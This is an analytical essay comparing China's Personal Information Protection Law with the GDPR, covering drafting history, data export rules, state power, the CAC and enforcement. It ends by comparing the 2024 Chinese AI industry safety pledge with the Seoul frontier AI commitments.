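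In November 2020, the US-China Business Council (2020), which represents American companies, complained that the draft law did not clearly allow companies to process data on the basis of legitimate interests, and that it gave employers no legal basis for handling employees' data. In August 2021, after committee members, companies and experts had asked for it, legislators added a legal basis for human resources management. Two days later they narrowed it to management under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts. They never added legitimate interests as a legal basis, so the omission was probably deliberate, although the gazette records no reason for it.

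The PIPL also allows companies and officials to handle personal information without consent when they need it to respond to a public health emergency. This ground came from China's experience of the COVID-19 pandemic. Liu explained that big data had helped with epidemic control and the return to work. The GDPR has no separate ground for public health emergencies, but its grounds for vital interests and tasks in the public interest can allow similar uses.

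#### Sensitive data and individual rights

The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. The PIPL defines sensitive data as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include financial accounts and location tracking, which are not on the GDPR's list, but leave out political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation.

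Creemers, Shi and Dudley's *Translation* (2020) of the first draft shows that the drafters listed race and ethnicity as sensitive information and named discrimination as one of the harms. The final text omits race and ethnicity, replaces the reference to discrimination with one to dignity, and adds all personal information about children under 14. The gazette records that committee members had asked for the protection of children, but does not explain why race and ethnicity were removed. Because the Chinese list is not exhaustive, information about someone's ethnicity may still count as sensitive if its misuse could easily harm that person. But a regulator or judge would have to decide that, whereas the GDPR lists ethnic origin explicitly.

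Legislators added the right to portability, which lets people move their data from one company to another, late in the drafting process, in August 2021. They openly acknowledged the foreign influence, saying that committee members, government departments, experts and members of the public had suggested following the laws of other countries and regions. The right resembles the European one, but it applies only under conditions set by the CAC, so the regulator decides when a customer can move records from one shopping app to another.

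Some of the changes favour individuals. Close relatives may see, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. The GDPR leaves the data of the dead to national law. The drafters took the idea from the Civil Code, which already let relatives sue over harm to a dead person's name, image or reputation.

#### Duties, platforms and fines

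The rule on unfair pricing responds to a common complaint in China that companies use their data on loyal customers to charge them more. The practice's popular name translates roughly as "big data killing the familiar". Legislators added the ban in August 2021, and Han Kun's note on the final draft links both the ban and the portability right to the orderly development of the platform economy. The PIPL also requires companies that use automated systems for marketing to offer an untargeted option or a convenient way to refuse.

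The PIPL leaves companies less room than the GDPR to judge when an impact assessment is needed. Under the GDPR, a company first has to consider whether a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. The PIPL requires an assessment before a company handles any sensitive data, uses personal information to make automated decisions, shares or publishes it, sends it abroad, or does anything else with it that has a major influence on individuals. The company must keep the report for at least three years.

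The breach rules are harder to compare because China's law requires notice "immediately", which sounds stricter than the GDPR's 72 hours but doesn't specify exactly when a company would be late. Under China's law, a company does not have to inform the people affected if it has effectively prevented any harm, although the regulator can still require it to do so.

Legislators added duties for large platforms in April 2021, at the suggestion of government departments and experts. They cover companies that provide important platform services, have very many users and run complex businesses. Such a company must set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish regular reports on how it protects personal information. It must also help enforce the rules by no longer serving any business on its platform that seriously breaks them.

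The PIPL sets a higher percentage of turnover for fines than the GDPR, but its maximum fine is not necessarily higher in every case. The law does not specify whether turnover means worldwide or Chinese turnover, or which of its two limits applies when they differ. Both limits apply only to serious violations. The PIPL also penalizes individuals more directly than the GDPR does. In serious cases, the managers responsible face fines of up to 1 million yuan, and regulators can bar them from senior posts for a period.

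#### The pattern in the changes

Li and Chen argue that the drafters also adapted the GDPR by making it vaguer. For example, both laws limit how long a company may keep data. The GDPR allows longer storage for archives, research and statistics, with safeguards. The PIPL accepts any exception in a law or administrative regulation, so the government can extend the period without amending the statute. Li and Chen think such gaps let Chinese authorities interpret the borrowed rules in their own way. Some of the vagueness may have a more ordinary cause, since Liu said the draft left room for theoretical questions still in dispute.

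They also observe that nothing China borrowed conflicts with the state's security interests. This fits their theory but does little to test it, because few rules on how companies treat customers would conflict with those interests. Among China's changes, the CAC's role in portability and the storage rules increase state control, but the rule on prices protects consumers and the employee ground helps companies. The first article of the 2020 draft listed the "free flow" of personal information among the law's aims, much as the GDPR protects free movement of data within the EU. The final law mentions only its "rational use", a small deletion that fits the security theory well.

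### How each law controls transfers abroad

Under the GDPR, a company that wants to send personal data out of Europe starts with the destination:

1. It checks whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for that country. As GDPR.eu's *Art. 45 GDPR Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision* sets out, the Commission considers the rule of law, human rights and legislation on matters such as national security. If there is a decision, the transfer needs no specific authorisation.
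2. If there is none, the company needs a safeguard. The usual choice is a set of standard clauses approved by the Commission, which the recipient signs. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling of 2020, the sender also has to check whether the destination's laws would let the authorities there defeat the protection in the contract.
3. If no safeguard is available, the company can turn to narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent from a customer who knows the risks.

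The PIPL sets some requirements for all transfers and offers three main routes for making them. A company must assess the impact in advance, tell people who will receive their information and why, and obtain their separate consent. Li and Chen read the consent requirement as an addition to the three routes, so consent can never replace them, whereas in Europe it sometimes can. The law's text leaves some doubt about whether every transfer needs consent, because Article 13 waives consent when another legal ground applies.

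- **Standard contract.** The sender and the foreign recipient sign a contract written by the CAC. The October 2020 draft would have let the parties write their own agreement, but legislators made the official text compulsory in April 2021. This brought the law closer to the European method and gave the CAC more control.
- **Certification.** A specialised body certifies the company's protection of personal information under the CAC's rules. The GDPR also recognises certification as a safeguard.
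- **Security assessment.** The CAC examines the planned transfer before it takes place. Rules from 2022 direct it to consider risks to national security and the public interest as well as to individuals and organisations.

The security assessment has no counterpart in the GDPR. Li and Chen attribute it and the local storage rule largely to the Cybersecurity Law, which already applied such controls to critical infrastructure. The PIPL extended local storage to any company whose data holdings reach a size set by the CAC. In its comments on the second draft, *美中贸易全国委员会关于《中华人民共和国个人信息保护法（草案二次审议稿）》的反馈意见* (2021), the US-China Business Council asked legislators to delete this rule because it was inconsistent with the GDPR and Californian law, and argued that the quantity of data is a poor measure of risk. Legislators kept the rule, and quantity became the main test of which route a company must take.

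The first thresholds were low. Under the 2022 rules, a company needed a security assessment if it held data on more than a million people, or if it had sent abroad the data of 100,000 people, or the sensitive data of 10,000, since the start of the previous year. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed them and began counting from 1 January of the current year:

| People whose data the company has sent abroad this year | What it needs |
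|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive data | None of the three routes |
| From 100,000 to just under 1 million, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need a security assessment however much data they export, and so does anyone who exports "important data", a category the authorities define on security grounds. Some transfers are exempt and do not count towards the totals, such as those necessary to deliver a foreign purchase, book a hotel or manage staff under lawful workplace rules. Free trade zones may draw up lists of the data they still restrict and exempt the rest. The CAC's certification measures, in force since 1 January 2026, use the same middle band.

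#### One company under both laws

Suppose a Japanese furniture retailer has subsidiaries in Germany and China. Each wants to send its customers' names, addresses and purchase histories to the head office in Tokyo, which plans to run a loyalty scheme.

The German subsidiary needs a legal ground for the scheme, perhaps consent or legitimate interests, and has to tell its customers about the transfer. Japan has had an adequacy decision since 2019, so the records can then go to Tokyo. The transfer route is the same for 3,000 customers or 3 million. If the subsidiary sent the records to a call centre in India, which has no adequacy decision, it would normally sign the standard clauses with it. The subsidiary would also have to examine whether Indian law gave the authorities too much access to the data.

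The Chinese subsidiary has 300,000 customers. Since the PIPL has no legitimate interests ground, the subsidiary would probably ask for their consent to the scheme and separate consent to the transfer. It would carry out an impact assessment, sign the CAC's standard contract with the company in Tokyo, and file both documents with the provincial branch of the CAC within ten working days of the contract taking effect. It could use certification instead of the standard contract. Before the 2024 relaxation, the same transfer would have required a security assessment.

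With 80,000 customers, the subsidiary could skip the contract and the certification, but it would still have to give its customers notice and the other general protections. With 1.2 million, it would have to apply for a security assessment and wait for approval before sending any records. It would also need an assessment if the records included the bank details of 12,000 customers, regardless of how many customers it had in total.

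The subsidiary would follow the same procedure for sending data out of China whether the recipient was in India or Japan, although its risk assessment would have to consider Indian law if it chose India. In Germany, the company judges whether an Indian recipient can protect the data, and a regulator may challenge that judgment later. If a transfer from China is large or sensitive enough, the CAC makes the judgment before the data leave the country.

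## How state control works under the privacy law

The CAC's power to decide which records may leave the country is part of a wider arrangement that scholars often call state-centric. Alex He's *State-Centric Data Governance in China* (2023) uses the term for a system that pursues economic growth and national security together and ranks the protection of individuals below both. Here it means, more narrowly, that the state supervises how everyone else uses data but faces only light constraints itself. These two claims need separate evidence, because a government could police companies closely and still accept strict limits on its own agencies.

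### The rules for state bodies

The PIPL's section on state organs consists of five short articles, 33 to 37. "State organ" is a broad term. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, noted in DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021) that in the first draft it covered legislatures, courts, prosecutors and military commissions as well as government departments at every level. In the final text from the National People's Congress, Article 37 extends the rules to any other organisation that a law or regulation authorises to manage public affairs.

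Under Article 34, a state organ may handle personal information to carry out its statutory duties. It must stay within the powers and follow the procedures set by laws or administrative regulations, and it may not handle more information than the duties require. Article 13 waives the consent requirement for statutory duties. Article 35 requires the organ to notify the people concerned unless a law or administrative regulation requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, or notice would impede its duties. Article 36 requires it to store the data in mainland China and to carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad.

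The exceptions to notice also limit the right of access. Article 45 lets people see and copy their data unless one of those exceptions applies, so an agency that may lawfully withhold notice may also refuse requests for access. The law's text does not require the agency to get permission before deciding that notice would impede its work.

According to Horsley, the first draft would have barred state organs from publishing or sharing personal information, even with other state organs, without consent or legal authorisation. The final law's section on state organs has no such ban. Articles 23 and 25 still require any handler to obtain separate consent before sharing or publishing data, but an agency can argue that its statutory duties exempt it.

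Suppose a Chinese city's housing office collects the bank records of applicants for subsidised flats to check that they have low incomes. It doesn't need their consent, but it does need a law or administrative regulation authorising it to do this. It should tell applicants about the check, unless it concludes that a warning would help dishonest applicants hide their money. In that case it may also refuse to show an applicant the file. If the office misuses the records, Article 68 requires its superiors, or the authorities in charge of personal information, to order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. The article does not mention a fine for the office itself.

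A German housing office would not need consent either, since the GDPR lets public bodies process data for tasks that the law gives them. German law also exempts most public authorities from fines, as the GDPR permits. But the office could normally withhold the file from an applicant only under legislation that meets the GDPR's test of necessity and proportionality. The applicant could complain to a data protection authority that takes no orders from the government, and also sue the office.

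Neither example involves the police or the security agencies, the parts of the state that watch people most closely. The GDPR does not apply to national security, which remains the responsibility of the member states, and it leaves policing to a separate directive. The PIPL has no such exclusions, so on paper its principles also bind the Chinese police. Comparing the PIPL's exceptions with the GDPR alone therefore overstates the difference between China and Europe. But the police directive requires independent supervision of how European police use personal data.

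Comparing China with Brazil avoids some of this difficulty, because Brazil's privacy law also exempts public security, national defence and criminal investigations. Wang, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond*, note that exempt activities in Brazil must still respect basic data protection principles. They find a greater imbalance in China, where individuals gained significant rights against companies but state bodies kept more room for interpretation. They give the example of facial recognition. Article 26 of the PIPL allows cameras and identification equipment in public places when public security requires them, but the law does not define public security.

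### Foreign courts and governments

The PIPL also lets the Chinese state control foreign governments' access to data. Under Article 41, nobody may give a foreign court or law enforcement agency personal information stored in mainland China without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. A company in Shanghai that receives an American court order for its customers' records may therefore have to choose between disobeying the American court and breaking Chinese law.

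The GDPR contains a milder version of this rule. Its Article 48 gives a foreign court's order legal force in the EU only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, a company may still be able to hand over the data if it has another legal ground for the transfer, whereas the Chinese rule requires an official's approval.

Two further articles concern retaliation. Article 42 lets the CAC restrict or forbid the supply of personal information to foreign organisations and individuals that violate Chinese citizens' data rights or harm China's national security or public interest. Article 43 lets China respond in kind when another country adopts "discriminatory" personal information protection measures against it. The first published English translation of the final law called this response "retaliatory", which the translators later corrected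 to "reciprocal". Neither article specifies what evidence the authorities need or gives the foreign party a way to appeal. European authorities can also stop transfers to a country, but only if they find that the data lack adequate protection there.

### A regulator inside the party-state

The CAC, as the lead regulator, organises the writing of detailed rules, including those for facial recognition and artificial intelligence. It and other responsible departments can question people, copy contracts and records, inspect premises and, with a senior official's approval, seize equipment. European data protection authorities have similar investigative powers, but Article 52 of the GDPR requires them to act with "complete independence" and forbids their members to take instructions from anyone.

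The CAC, by contrast, is the office of a party commission under Xi Jinping. In an interview with Kuo (2023, *In a League of Its Own*), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University explained that this commission brings together the heads of all the important party and state bodies. To stop a powerful ministry from collecting too much data, the CAC would probably have to confront a member of the commission it serves.

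It is also unclear whether anyone can take the CAC to court. DigiChina found few lawsuits against its local counterparts and none against the central agency. In 2019, a Harbin court held that the local counterpart was not an administrative organ and could not be sued as one. In a Shanghai case a year later, the local counterpart apparently accepted that it was a proper defendant, and the court dismissed the claim for another reason. A company that disagrees with the result of a security assessment for data exports can only ask the CAC to reassess the transfer, and the second result is final. The CAC's older rules on punishments do allow appeals and lawsuits in principle. Unlike most Chinese regulators, the agency does not publish its budget or an annual report on open government.

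Other departments also enforce the PIPL, and they don't always agree. Wang and colleagues recall an old complaint about Chinese data regulation, "nine dragons governing the waters", meaning that too many agencies claimed authority or none took responsibility. EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China* reports that a dispute over powers between the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security helped to stall earlier rules. By 2018 the leadership had moved the work to the national legislature, where it could control the result more closely. Given this history, it would be a mistake to treat the Chinese state as a single actor with a single interest in data.

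### Does the law restrain the state?

Creemers's *China's emerging data protection framework* (2022), a review of government documents and Chinese scholarship, found that the PIPL creates no "meaningful constraints on data collection and use by the state". He argues that the law mainly regulates the relationship between large technology companies and consumers, and helps to prevent cybercrime. The broad exceptions in Article 35 and the law's history both support his view. According to The China Project's *China's data legislation matures* (2022), when scholars first called for a data protection law, government bodies and state-owned enterprises held most of the data and had little interest in limiting their own behaviour. Support for a law grew as private companies collected more data and thefts and frauds became notorious.

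Horsley found several legal tools that a citizen or prosecutor could use against an agency. The Civil Code requires state organs and their staff to keep personal information confidential. Rules on open government information let people see and correct records about themselves, and go to court if an agency refuses. Prosecutors have brought criminal cases against officials, including police officers, who leaked or sold data.

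Horsley also described the limits of these tools. Chinese courts cannot hear administrative lawsuits about defence or foreign policy, and they are reluctant to rule on national security. In December 2020, the Supreme People's Court added personal information disputes to its list of recognised civil claims, which made it easier to sue companies and private persons, but it did not add these disputes to its list of claims against government agencies. Horsley called the draft's application to all state organs "largely aspirational" and urged legislators to give citizens explicit ways to enforce their rights against the state. The final law lets people sue any handler that rejects a request to see, correct or delete their data, but sets out no special procedure for suing a state organ.

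In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Mark Jia (2024) asks why a government that runs a vast surveillance system would want a privacy law. The combination is common. Of the more than 130 countries with data privacy laws, the NGO Freedom House rates around 35 as "not free" and about 40 as "partly free". Jia considers three familiar explanations for China: the government wanted to build trust in the digital economy, gain influence abroad and protect national security. He accepts each played a part, but thinks even together they leave important developments unexplained.

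Jia's own explanation is that the central leadership was seeking legitimacy. Chinese people quickly came to depend on digital services, a black market in their data flourished, and a series of scandals made them angry. Party bodies began to describe privacy violations as a source of social instability. By punishing data thieves, greedy companies and careless local governments, the central leadership could present itself as the guardian of citizens' privacy and soften criticism of its own surveillance. Jia concludes that China's leaders enacted privacy laws to maintain the surveillance state.

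Some of Jia's evidence concerns limits on officials. In 2019 a national legislative office declared that local regulations letting traffic police search drivers' phones were unlawful because they violated the privacy of correspondence. Jia also points to the rise of lawsuits, under the party's control, in which prosecutors sue state organs over data abuses. He rejects the idea that the privacy laws are only for show, though he agrees with Creemers that they contain large exceptions for state surveillance, which he calls "unreviewable".

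Jia also answers the objection that the party wanted the law as a weapon against powerful technology companies. The government published its draft before its best-known clash with the industry, an October 2020 speech in which Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Financial, criticised financial regulators. The timing is good evidence against the objection for the law as a whole, but weaker evidence for the duties on large platforms, which legislators added in April 2021.

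Much of the disagreement between Creemers and Jia comes from their different uses of "the state". Jia's examples mostly concern local governments and individual officials, while Creemers is describing the state's power as a whole. The leadership can use privacy law to discipline a county police officer for selling records and still accept no limit on what the Ministry of Public Security collects. The phone-search decision relied on the constitution and came two years before the PIPL, so it is better evidence of the leadership's attitude than of the law's strength. Creemers is more convincing on the central and security agencies, since neither Horsley nor Jia describes a case in which the PIPL stopped such an agency from collecting data.

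Jia's theory has a weakness too, because it fits both the government punishing companies and the government leaving its own surveillance alone. But it also makes a more specific prediction, that the authorities will concentrate on the abuses ordinary people complain about and publicise the action they take.

### Three meanings of risk

Regulators may understand the PIPL and the GDPR differently even where the two laws use the same words. *Same text, different meaning* (2025) examines the word "risk", which both laws use to decide how much protection data need. The paper applies focal point theory, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to settle on the option that stands out to all of them. For example, two friends meeting in a strange city without having agreed on a place may both go to the main railway station. Similarly, officials,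 judges and companies that have to apply a vague legal term may settle on the meaning that their shared experience makes obvious.

The article looks for these obvious meanings in earlier Chinese legislation, court practice and public concerns, and finds three:

- **Large-scale participation.** Data use is risky when it involves a great many people. The PIPL's special duties for large platforms are an example of a rule that fits this idea.
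- **Economic loss.** People may lose money, for instance to a fraudster or through unfair prices.
- **Threats from third parties.** The danger comes from outsiders, such as thieves, rather than from the organisation to which people gave their data.

The GDPR refers more broadly to risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons". These risks can include the humiliation of a single person who loses no money, and they can come from the organisation that holds the data. The Chinese emphasis on third parties also makes limits on the state seem less urgent, because a strong state looks like part of the solution if the main threat to citizens' data comes from criminals.

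*Same text, different meaning* uses the three ideas to explain why the laws differ in how they define personal information, regulate automated decisions and design enforcement authorities. It suggests that Chinese enforcement can look like a performance to outsiders because they do not share its priorities. The argument is plausible, but someone who studies a country's past laws and cases will usually find a theme that fits its newest law. The three ideas also do not account well for some of the PIPL's language, such as the reference to human dignity in its definition of sensitive information. Enforcement since 2021 is a more independent test of the argument.

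### The DiDi case

The largest penalty, the US$1.2 billion fine on DiDi, came early, in July 2022. The CAC had opened a cybersecurity review of the company on 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock market. The regulator stopped DiDi from registering new users and soon ordered app stores to remove its apps for illegally collecting personal information. The review took more than a year, although the rules then in force allowed three and a half months at most.

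The size of the fine shows that the CAC uses the PIPL's percentage limit in practice. The fixed limit of 50 million yuan is only about US$7 million, so the CAC must have calculated the penalty from DiDi's turnover, as the GDPR also allows. The CAC would have had no reason to use this rule on one of the country's best-known companies if China had borrowed it only for show.

The CAC's reasons for acting are harder to establish. DigiChina reports that DiDi may have angered the agency by going ahead with the share sale after the CAC asked for a delay. Existing rules did not clearly give the CAC authority to review a foreign listing. Eight days after opening its review of DiDi, the agency proposed rules that would give it that authority over companies holding data on more than a million people. The CAC published a list of DiDi's unlawful practices but withheld the full decision, although a 2021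 reform of the law on administrative penalties called for publishing decisions with social impact. It also reviewed two other companies and announced no decision in either case.

Privacy violations may well have been part of the DiDi case, since the published list described many of them. But the sequence of events suggests that the foreign share sale prompted the review. Other companies could learn from the case that the CAC was willing to impose enormous fines, but not which violations were serious enough to bring one.

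### Claims in court

In a more ordinary case, a hotel guest in China surnamed Zuo sued a hotel group based in France because it had sent personal data to third parties outside China without separate consent. Zuo won, and the Guangzhou Internet Court released the judgment in 2024. According to the lawyer Chiang Ling Li, in *First case on PIPL's extraterritorial scope highlights key compliance priorities*, this was the first final ruling on the PIPL's reach beyond China's borders.

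The hotel needed some of Zuo's data to provide the room, and the PIPL does not require consent for data processing that is necessary to fulfil a contract. But the group's privacy policy also allowed it to share data with companies not involved in the booking. The group argued that this was normal industry practice. As Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains, the court held that uses such as marketing and customer profiling went beyond the minimum the booking required. The group therefore needed separate consent, which it had not obtained.

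The court ordered the defendants to apologise in writing, delete Zuo's data and pay 20,000 yuan (US$2,786) in compensation, and dismissed the other claims. According to China Briefing's *China's PIPL in Action*, a higher court in Guangzhou largely upheld the judgment on appeal but cancelled the deletion order because the defendants had already deleted the data.

The judges reasoned much as a European court might have. Like the GDPR, they distinguished what the contract required from what the company merely found useful. Legrand's theory that borrowed words take on a new meaning in a new legal culture fits this case poorly. In one respect the court was stricter than European law, and Chambers warns that a privacy policy written to GDPR standards may not satisfy the PIPL. But this is a single ruling against a foreign company, so we can't infer from it how a court would treat a Chinese state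 enterprise, let alone a police department.

Article 70 allows public-interest suits when a violation affects many people. Only prosecutors, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations chosen by the CAC can bring one, so a group cannot sue under it without the authorities' approval. The GDPR lets people authorise an independent non-profit group to act for them, and some European privacy groups have used this right to pursue regulators as well as companies. Chinese prosecutors can also sue government agencies, which ordinary claimants cannot do. Horsley noted that in December 2020 the Beijing authorities endorsed public-interest suits over personal information against both agencies and private parties. But prosecutors are state organs themselves, and the party can influence which agencies they challenge.

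### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have become much more active. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies announced a nationwide campaign against the unlawful collection and use of personal information. datenschutz notizen's *China's 2025 Personal Information Protection Campaign* notes that action against mobile apps was among the campaign's most visible parts. Many agencies are involved. The August 2025 issue of Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* reports that the Ministry of Public Security had named 33 apps for violations, a national computer virus centre had named 68, and Shanghai's telecommunications regulator had named 162 apps and mini-programs.

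A second campaign began in April 2026. By 19 August, the authorities had penalised more than 400 apps and software components, in some cases by having them removed from app stores, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). They had publicly named over 1,100 and told the makers of more than 4,000 to correct problems, so the usual response to a violation was an order to fix it. Common problems included collecting data for advertising without telling users, and giving them no way to turn off personalised advertisements.

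Regulators also began to punish companies for sending data abroad. In May 2025, the Shanghai branch of the CAC penalised a luxury brand's local affiliate that had sent customers' data to its global headquarters without using any of the permitted routes, obtaining separate consent or encrypting the data. In June 2026, it fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan for skipping required security assessments and transferring personal data illegally. The fine was a fifth of the PIPL's fixed limit and roughly one eight-hundredth of DiDi's fine. DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026) points out that Ctrip is based in Shanghai, which weakens the common belief that the export rules target only foreign companies.

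Published cases are not a representative sample, because the Shanghai branch releases far more of them than other branches do and chooses them partly to instruct other companies. In January 2026 it published eight such "model cases", which Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026) treats as a guide to how regulators interpret the law.

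One recent case concerns the facial recognition rule in Article 26. A property company in Chongqing had installed more than ten cameras at its premises and stored over 5,000 items of facial information, which it used to identify customers and match them with estate agents and others for marketing. The local branch of the CAC warned and fined the company because it had not properly informed its customers or obtained separate consent. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, knew of no earlier published case that directly involved Article 26, which had been in force for almost five years. The company penalised was a private business, although Article 26 applies to public places generally.

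This record fits the three meanings of risk fairly well. The app campaigns concern services with many users, and the police have concentrated on fraud and the trade in stolen data. Between 2020 and 2024, the police handled more than 40,000 criminal cases involving personal information. But European regulators also pay attention to large companies and data theft, so the pattern is only modest evidence of a distinctively Chinese idea of risk. The luxury brand and the hotel group broke rules on consent and transfers, and nobody had to show that customers had lost money.

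Jia's prediction fits the evidence somewhat better. The authorities have pursued abuses that annoy ordinary people, such as intrusive apps, and have publicised the results. Even Xinhua, the state news agency, acknowledges that the problem persists. Its *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) quotes a student who received sales calls immediately after registering with an education website and still does not know who has his data. The ten police cases in the report involve criminal gangs, hackers and corrupt insiders, and Xinhua presents the police as the public's protectors, much as Jia would expect.

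### Borrowed form, domestic substance?

The phrase is only partly accurate for privacy. China has borrowed much of the GDPR's substance, as well as its form, for dealings between companies and their customers. Companies have had to pay fines, change their apps and compensate a customer under rules that a European lawyer would recognise. Regulators have also checked thousands of apps, which would not have been necessary if lawmakers had wanted only the appearance of European law.

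The Chinese law's rules for state bodies differ from the GDPR's in the text itself. The law gives state bodies broad exceptions to notice requirements, sets no fines for them and creates no independent regulator. A reader can find these differences without knowing anything about Chinese practice, because the drafters wrote them into a statute that otherwise looks European.

The phrase fits supervision best. The CAC has many of the powers of a European data protection authority, but it belongs to the party-state and can use those powers for purposes unrelated to privacy, as the DiDi case suggests. Su and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Sovereignty*, add that other governments, including democratic ones, are seeking more control over data, so state control alone is not unique to China. China differs from the EU mainly in how little a citizen, judge or regulator can do when the central government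 collects the data.

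## The 2024 Chinese AI safety pledge beside the Seoul commitments

The AIIA pledge differs from the Seoul commitments in its text, as the PIPL does from the GDPR. Companies endorsed the pledge on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They promised to test their models and manage the risks, but they did not promise to stop if the risks proved too great.

### The two texts

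The Seoul commitments have an opening statement and eight numbered paragraphs. In the opening statement, companies promise a safety framework. The statement also lists best practices, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. The numbered paragraphs cover the framework and how companies will account for it. The table pairs the six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the nearest provisions in the Seoul text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments.

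| AIIA pledge | Nearest Seoul provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **I.** Safety team and named leader; risk management from development to deployment; "safety risk baselines"; measures for open-source releases | Risk assessment across the life cycle (I); thresholds (II–IV); roles and resources (VI) | AIIA has baselines instead of thresholds; Seoul has no open-source clause |
| **II.** Red-teaming before a release or update; tests of reasoning and of performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | AIIA stresses reliability in ordinary uses and does not mention outside testers |
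| **III.** Protection of training data and users' data | No direct equivalent | AIIA only |
| **IV.** Monitoring of software and hardware, penetration tests, emergency plans | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights | AIIA covers more systems but does not mention weights |
| **V.** Public information on safety measures, capabilities, suitable fields, limitations and risks | Similar public reports, plus a published safety framework (VII) | AIIA requires no framework |
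| **VI.** Research on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements"; AI that helps with society's problems | Research on societal risks; AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges | AIIA names agents and robots |
| None | Promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (IV) | Seoul only |
| None | Information sharing; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; labels for AI-generated content; an account of outsiders' role (VIII) | Seoul only |

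Both groups of companies make similar promises about routine safety work. They promise to put specific people in charge of safety, attack their own models before release, tell the public what the models can and cannot do, and carry out research. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, while the AIIA pledge applies to AI models in general, with some extra testing for large ones.

The AIIA pledge's lack of a promise to stop matters most when a test goes badly. Suppose a developer discovers, a week before release, that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily remove the safeguards. A company that signed in Seoul should already have defined the level of risk it considers intolerable, and it has promised not to release the model if safeguards can't keep the risk below that level. A company that signed only the AIIA pledge has to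 test the model, follow its own procedures for dealing with risks and warn the public, perhaps in the model's documentation. It could then release the model without clearly breaking any of the pledge's six commitments.

The Seoul promise also has loopholes. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk. But an outsider can at least compare what the company does with a limit it set beforehand.

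Some of the other omissions matter less. For example, Chinese regulation already covers labels for AI-generated content, so a voluntary promise would have added little. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, lists these labels among the compliance steps for public AI services.

The commitments found only in the Chinese pledge resemble ordinary corporate security work. The companies promise to check for data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material used to train a model. They also promise to encrypt operational data and control access to it, test their infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for emergencies. Singer considers these security requirements more comprehensive than Seoul's. The tests in medicine, finance and law examine whether AI is reliable in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, whether or not the model is at the frontier.

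The open-source clause covers a subject that the Seoul text does not mention, and Singer notes that Chinese developers are especially competitive in open-source AI. The clause requires only "appropriate" measures, and the companies decide what is appropriate.

### Baselines and thresholds

In Commitment I of the AIIA pledge, the companies promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which is the nearest thing in the pledge to a red line. CAICT reissued the pledge in July 2025 with the Chinese beside the English. The Chinese for "safety risk baselines" is 安全风险基线 (*anquan fengxian jixian*), in which *anquan* means both safety and security. The Chinese for "realistic" is closer to "that fit actual needs", which leaves each company to judge what it needs.

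Chinese has a separate word for threshold, 阈值 (*yuzhi*), and CAICT used it for the Seoul commitments in the same month that the AIIA issued its pledge. CAICT wrote in its 2024 report on managing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告*, that the Seoul companies had promised to set "risk thresholds" and to pause development and deployment if the risks were too great. Elsewhere in the report, it used "risk baseline" for the standard against which developers test their models with a Singaporean toolkit.

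A baseline is usually a minimum that a product must meet, while a threshold in the Seoul commitments is the most risk that a company will tolerate. For example, one company might require its chatbot to refuse 95% of harmful requests as a baseline. Another might set a threshold at the point where a chatbot can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that refuses 96% of harmful requests would meet the baseline, but it could still cross the threshold if its answers to the other 4% included good advice on growing a pathogen.

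CAICT does not always distinguish baselines from thresholds. Its 2026 report sometimes uses "safety baseline" to mean a minimum standard that developers should set at the design stage. But it also applies the term to OpenAI's rules, which it describes as allowing the company to deploy only models of medium risk or lower. A Chinese company could therefore write a baseline that works as a threshold.

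The pledge does not oblige it to do so. The Seoul companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and set out what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. The AIIA companies accepted none of these conditions for their baselines. A company could satisfy Commitment I with a strict limit on biological capabilities, or perhaps with an internal checklist about offensive language.

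CAICT's 2024 report advises companies to consider postponing or cancelling deployment when a high-priority risk has serious effects and they cannot reduce it quickly. However, it presents this as one option in a cost-benefit analysis, alongside accepting the risk or buying insurance. It also recommends that companies adjust their standard of acceptable risk flexibly. Following this advice might well lead a company to hold back a dangerous system, but does not commit it in advance to doing so.

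### Did the drafters work from the Seoul text?

In January 2025, Singer argued that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the pledge, citing similar wording in the promises on red-teaming, transparency, safety teams and research. He also noted that both are presented as industry self-regulation.

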